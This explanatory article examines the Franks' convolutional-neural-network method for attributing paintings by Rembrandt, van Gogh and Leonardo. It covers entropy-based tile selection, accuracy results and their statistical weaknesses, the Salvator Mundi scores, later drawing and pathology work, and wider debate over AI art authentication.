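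Human experts don't always know their own biases either, so lawyers also look at outside evidence, such as who is paying the expert. With a model, they could rerun the same case with only the client's name changed and see whether the answer changes.

The committee's draft note would allow this kind of evidence. A party could make up for a missing explanation by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Courts would also consider whether the tests resembled the case. If a program that reconstructs car crashes is right in 97 of 100 tests on dry roads, that is little help to a jury deciding about a crash on ice.

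## How did Frank use neural networks to judge who painted a picture?

Frank cut photographs of paintings into small squares, trained a neural network to tell one artist's squares from other people's, and averaged its scores to judge the whole picture. He started in 2018 with Andrea M. Frank, who had spent 35 years looking after image collections in university art departments, according to Leonardo/ISAST's *Andrea Frank*, a profile on an arts and science society's website. The couple founded a company, Art Eye-D Associates, for the work. It is unclear whether the company has ever had paying clients. Frank described the project to NVIDIA as "a serious amateur endeavor".

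Frank used a convolutional neural network (CNN), a program that learns from labelled examples to classify images by their visual patterns. In *This AI Can Spot an Art Forgery*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Frank (2021) describes two obstacles. A CNN normally needs thousands of examples, and no painter left that many pictures. It also handles only small images, and shrinking a painting to fit can destroy the details that identify its painter.

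### Choosing the tiles

Frank and Frank (2019), in *Salient Slices*, got around both obstacles with a five-step method:

1. Rescale every photograph to the same resolution, about 25 pixels per centimetre of canvas.
2. Cut it into overlapping square tiles.
3. Measure each tile's entropy, and keep the tile only if its entropy at least equals that of the whole picture.
4. Have the CNN score each remaining tile from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the artist in question almost certainly painted it.
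5. Average the scores. A result of 0.5 or more counts as an attribution to the artist.

Image entropy measures, in bits, how varied an image's pixel values are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels with grey level $k$. If a tile has a single grey level, $p$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. With two equally common levels, each contributes ½ × 1, for a total of 1 bit. With four, each contributes ¼ × 2, for a total of 2 bits. The Franks' images allowed 256 levels, so the maximum was 8 bits, and the van Gogh paintings averaged 7.43.

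The Franks guessed that a tile as varied as the whole picture would usually get the same classification as the picture. In a portrait, the rule tends to keep the face, hands and elaborate clothing and drop the plain background. The rule is crude because the formula doesn't account for where the pixels are, so a black and white checkerboard has the same entropy as a tile that is black on the left and white on the right.

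Only 15–20% of the tiles from the Rembrandt set passed, so the Franks overlapped the tiles to get more of them. At 92% overlap, a tile 450 pixels wide starts 36 pixels from its neighbour. Going from 50% to 92% overlap increased the training tiles of that size from about 1,000 to over 15,000, and accuracy rose from 83% to 100%. The extra tiles still came from the same few dozen paintings, so the CNN could learn little from them about how the artist's work varied from one picture to another.

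A simple CNN with five convolutional layers worked best. One larger, widely used network failed, attributing every tile to Rembrandt with a score of 1.

### Rembrandt and van Gogh

The 2019 study covered Rembrandt's portraits and van Gogh's landscapes. About half the images in each set were by other artists, and these ranged from very close imitations to pictures that only vaguely resembled Rembrandt's or van Gogh's work.

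| | Rembrandt | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 51 | 100 |
| Test images | 25 | 52 |
| Best accuracy | 100% | 94% |
| Accuracy with randomly chosen tiles | 71% | 80% |
| Range in cross-validation | 88–100% | 88–95% |
| Best tile size in pixels | 450 | 100 and 150 combined |

The best Rembrandt tiles covered about 17 cm of canvas, roughly the size of a face, while the smaller van Gogh tiles covered 4 cm. The Franks inferred that van Gogh is distinguished by his brushwork and Rembrandt by his composition. This was surprising because many connoisseurs believe that brushwork always reveals who painted a picture. The inference is plausible for Rembrandt, who had about 100 students trying to paint like him. But each pixel covered about 0.4 mm of canvas, so the images given to the CNN didn't show the finest marks. The Franks tried doubling the resolution, which made the results worse,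 but they noticed that blur in the photographs became visible at that scale.

The best accuracies are probably too high. A CNN goes through its training images many times, and the Franks saved a copy after each pass. They then ran all the copies on the test paintings and picked the one that did best. A system that was right 89% of the time would get 25 out of 25 by luck about once in twenty tries, and the Franks had more than two dozen copies to choose from. They also seem to have used the test paintings to decide how to combine the two van Gogh tile sizes. The cross-validation ranges, which come from rotating the paintings held back for testing, are a better guide to the system's accuracy.

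The Franks then tried nine works that experts had argued over and a known van Gogh fake by the forger John Myatt. The system agreed with current scholarly opinion on all but one. Frank and Frank (2020), in *Analysis of Dutch Master Paintings with Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the scores for the six disputed Rembrandts, but a footnote gives different scores for four of them:

| Painting | Scholars' view | Main score | Footnote score |
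|---|---|---|---|
| *Man with the Golden Helmet* | School of Rembrandt | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| *Portrait of a Young Gentleman* | Rembrandt | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| *Portrait of Elisabeth Bas* | Ferdinand Bol | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| *The Polish Rider* | Rembrandt | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| *The Auctioneer* | Follower of Rembrandt | 0.29 | None |
| *Portrait of a Young Woman* | Rembrandt | 0.82 | None |

Both sets of scores lead to the same verdicts, but *The Polish Rider* is a close call in one and nearly certain in the other. Frank told NVIDIA that the system might be wrong but "it will be consistent and it will be objective". A finished model will give the same picture the same score every time, but retraining it may change that score.

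The one disagreement was over *Man with the Golden Helmet*, a portrait of an old soldier that its Berlin museum stopped attributing to Rembrandt in 1985. The museum's scholars thought it unlike Rembrandt to put such thick paint on the helmet next to a flatly painted face and robe. The Franks replied that their CNN did little better than chance when given only small details of Rembrandts, so attributions based on fine surface features might be unreliable. That doesn't follow, because an expert standing in front of the canvas may see things this CNN can't detect in a photograph. The Franks suggested more persuasively that several people may have worked on the picture, in which case an uncharacteristic robe wouldn't rule out Rembrandt as the painter of the face. The CNN also classed the area where the face meets the robe as not Rembrandt's.

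The Franks looked for such divisions with probability maps, which colour each part of a picture according to the average score of the tiles covering it. In the portrait of the preacher Johannes Wtenbogaert, the map marked the upper hand as very unlikely to be Rembrandt's. The Rembrandt scholar Ernst van de Wetering also thought an assistant had painted the hands. In *Flora*, van de Wetering doubted that Rembrandt painted the hand holding the flowers, but the CNN attributed it to him. The Franks warned that people are tempted to use a map to tell a story about how a painting came about, and that a coherent story doesn't make the technique more accurate.

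The CNN's ability to correct the experts is also limited, because it learned from their judgments. The Rembrandt Research Project, a committee of Dutch art historians, had approved every Rembrandt in the 2019 dataset. By 1989 the committee's verdicts had left only 250 accepted Rembrandts, compared with 711 in an early 20th-century estimate, but it later restored about 90. If the committee was wrong about a training picture, the CNN learned the same mistake.

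### The *Salvator Mundi*

Leonardo da Vinci was a much harder case because experts attribute fewer than 20 surviving paintings to him. The disputed *Salvator Mundi*, a picture of Christ with one hand raised in blessing, sold for $450.3 million in 2017. Frank and Frank (2020), in *A Neural Network Looks at Leonardo's(?) Salvator Mundi*, trained models on 12 Leonardo images and kept two for testing. One of the two was *La Bella Principessa*, a pastel portrait whose attribution is also disputed.

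The best five-layer model got 97% of the test images right, and the best eight-layer model got all of them. But 31 of the 33 test images were by other artists, so a program that labelled every image "not Leonardo" would have scored 94%. The Franks guarded against this by rejecting any model that missed either Leonardo. Two pictures are still a very weak test, because a model that misses three real Leonardos in ten would get both right about half the time. And if *La Bella Principessa* isn't a Leonardo, the rule favoured models that mistake imitations for his work.

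Frank and Frank knew the test set was inadequate, so they looked for other evidence. Their successful models classified *Seated Bacchus*, which experts had once wrongly attributed to Leonardo, as not by him. The Franks also randomly reshuffled the comparison pictures into four new training and test sets to see whether the results depended on their own selection.

The best eight-layer and five-layer models from the hand-picked set gave the *Salvator Mundi* 0.74 and 0.62. Seven eight-layer models from the random sets gave it between 0.55 and 0.93. All of these scores count as attributions to Leonardo, but the higher ones tended to come from models that wrongly attributed more of the other pictures to him. The model that gave 0.93 had six of these false positives, while one that made no mistakes gave 0.55. The number of false positives accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in the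 scores (R² = 0.81). A straight line through the seven results predicts a score of about 0.57 for a model with no false positives, only just above the threshold.

The maps attributed the face to Leonardo but not the blessing hand or part of the background. A restorer had completely repainted the background, which fits that result. But the face had also been considerably damaged, and the Franks concluded that the restorer had done a magnificent job there. If restoration can explain both a low score and a high one, the map is weak evidence of who painted a damaged area. Experts also disagree about the hand. The art historian Carmen Bambach thought that Leonardo's assistant Boltraffio may have painted much of the picture but that Leonardo painted the hand, which is almost the reverse of the CNN's result.

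Press accounts drew opposite conclusions from the study. NVIDIA reported that the painting was "likely a genuine da Vinci", with assistants responsible for the right arm and hand. *Seeing Through Forgeries*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Leonardo hadn't painted all of it, and its headline was about identifying a "Da Vinci Forgery". The headline is wrong, because a picture that Leonardo painted with an assistant isn't a forgery. The Franks hoped the painting would take "its rightful place" among Leonardo's works, but a score of 0.55 from a random-set model with a perfect test record can't support so strong an endorsement.

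### Drawings and biopsy slides

The Franks later studied drawings, which are more easily damaged than paintings and may combine materials such as chalk and ink. In *Analysis, attribution, and authentication of drawings with convolutional neural networks* (Frank and Frank, 2022), they reported that their networks distinguished Raphael's drawings from those of admirers, imitators and forgers with more than 90% accuracy. This seems to be their most recent art study.

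Frank also applied the method to cancer diagnosis, where images are enormous and examples can be scarce. In *Resource-Frugal Classification and Analysis of Pathology Slides Using Image Entropy*, Frank (2020) used 84 slides of lung tissue to train and test CNNs that distinguish two kinds of lung cancer. The networks were small enough to run on a phone, and the best classified 25 of 26 test slides correctly.

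Frank also tested the models on 12 more slides, mostly from different hospitals and laboratories and chosen because they looked unusual. The early painting studies would have benefited from a similar check. Accuracy generally fell and varied much more with tile size, though the best models using entropy still got 11 slides right. With a simpler method, which filtered out tiles that were mostly background, the models got at most 10 right. Frank called entropy's advantage clear, and it did better at most tile sizes, but the two best results differ by only one slide. Sorting tiles by entropy also took 50 times as long.

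Frank received two US patents in 2025, according to Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors. Their titles suggest that both relate to the medical work: No. 12,211,206, "Multistage region-of-interest identification in medical images" (January 28), and No. 12,373,917, "Digital tissue segmentation and viewing" (July 29).

### How much should a score count?

In the 2021 essay on machine-made art, Frank considered why people care so much about who made a picture. He argued that AI can satisfy any aesthetic criterion that people can spell out, including novelty and surprise, and can even fake an artist's intentions if it has enough examples, but that it can't provide a link to another person. He compared a painting to Abraham Lincoln's autograph, which loses its value once someone shows it to be fake, even if the copy is perfect. He concluded that machines would remain artists' tools,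 provided that artists made their own presence felt. He also foresaw that AI that responds to language could make art to order without an artist. Such systems are now common, so it matters more than it did in 2021 that artists make their presence felt.

The same link to a person makes attribution worth a lot of money, and AI verdicts have become contentious. *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* (Kallir, 2026) describes disputes in which leading scholars rejected AI findings on versions of Caravaggio's *The Lute Player* and Rubens's *The Bath of Diana*. Kallir, the leading authority on the Austrian artist Egon Schiele, argues that experts also weigh materials, ownership records and the way an artist developed, while AI has only photographs of varying quality. Frank's system is open to this objection because it takes no account of a picture's history. But Kallir accepts that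 fear of lawsuits has led many experts to stop giving opinions. Frank made a similar point to NVIDIA, arguing that AI could assess works that experts won't risk their reputations on.

Kallir's institute receives more than 100 supposed Schieles a year, and about 95% of them turn out not to be his. So few genuine pictures can make a system's approvals less reliable than they were in tests where about half the pictures were genuine. If five of 100 pictures are real and the system is right 90% of the time on both real and false ones, it will approve four or five real pictures and nine or ten false ones, so about two-thirds of its approvals will be wrong. Many of the false ones are probably easier to spot than the Franks' comparison pictures, which would improve the odds. Even so, a score of 0.74 doesn't mean a 74% chance that Leonardo painted the picture. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score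 can't tell you* similarly argues that the 85.7% an AI service gave one version of *The Lute Player* is more precise than it is clear.

The Franks acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that no training set can include every past or future imitation, so a new kind of forgery might fool the system. They thought the method would work poorly on abstract art, since the distinctive parts of a Jackson Pollock may be its sparse edges. Models also failed outside the genre they were trained on, and those trained on van Gogh's landscapes couldn't tell a genuine self-portrait from a forgery. The Franks hoped the tool would sharpen an expert's eye, but added, "we know it will never be a replacement".

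Researchers are still working on the same problems. *Enhancing Authorship Attribution with Synthetic Paintings* (2026), which cites the Franks' paper on Dutch masters, explores whether artificial pictures can make up for the shortage of real ones. *Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human-Robot Collaborative Paintings* (2026) also classifies pictures piece by piece, to tell a person's brushwork from a robot's, and warns against overconfidence in automated authentication. *A deep learning perspective on Rubens' attribution* (2025) offers only preliminary conclusions about disputed works such as *Samson and Delilah*. Anyone can now upload a picture to a chatbot and ask who painted it, but *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art* (2025) warns that chatbots may credit AI-generated imitations to real artists.

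Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues (2025) proposed voluntary standards for the field in *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication*. The Swiss company Art Recognition, which sells AI authentication and so has a commercial interest in how people judge such tools, developed the standards with the Center for Art Law, a US nonprofit. Under the framework, developers should disclose their methods and training data in plain language and work with art experts throughout, according to the Center for Art Law's *Guidelines for AI and Art Authentication*. The Franks had already done much of this by 2019. Andrea Frank chose the pictures, and the couple posted their code and datasets online, so other researchers could try the method on paintings that had not been used to choose the best model.
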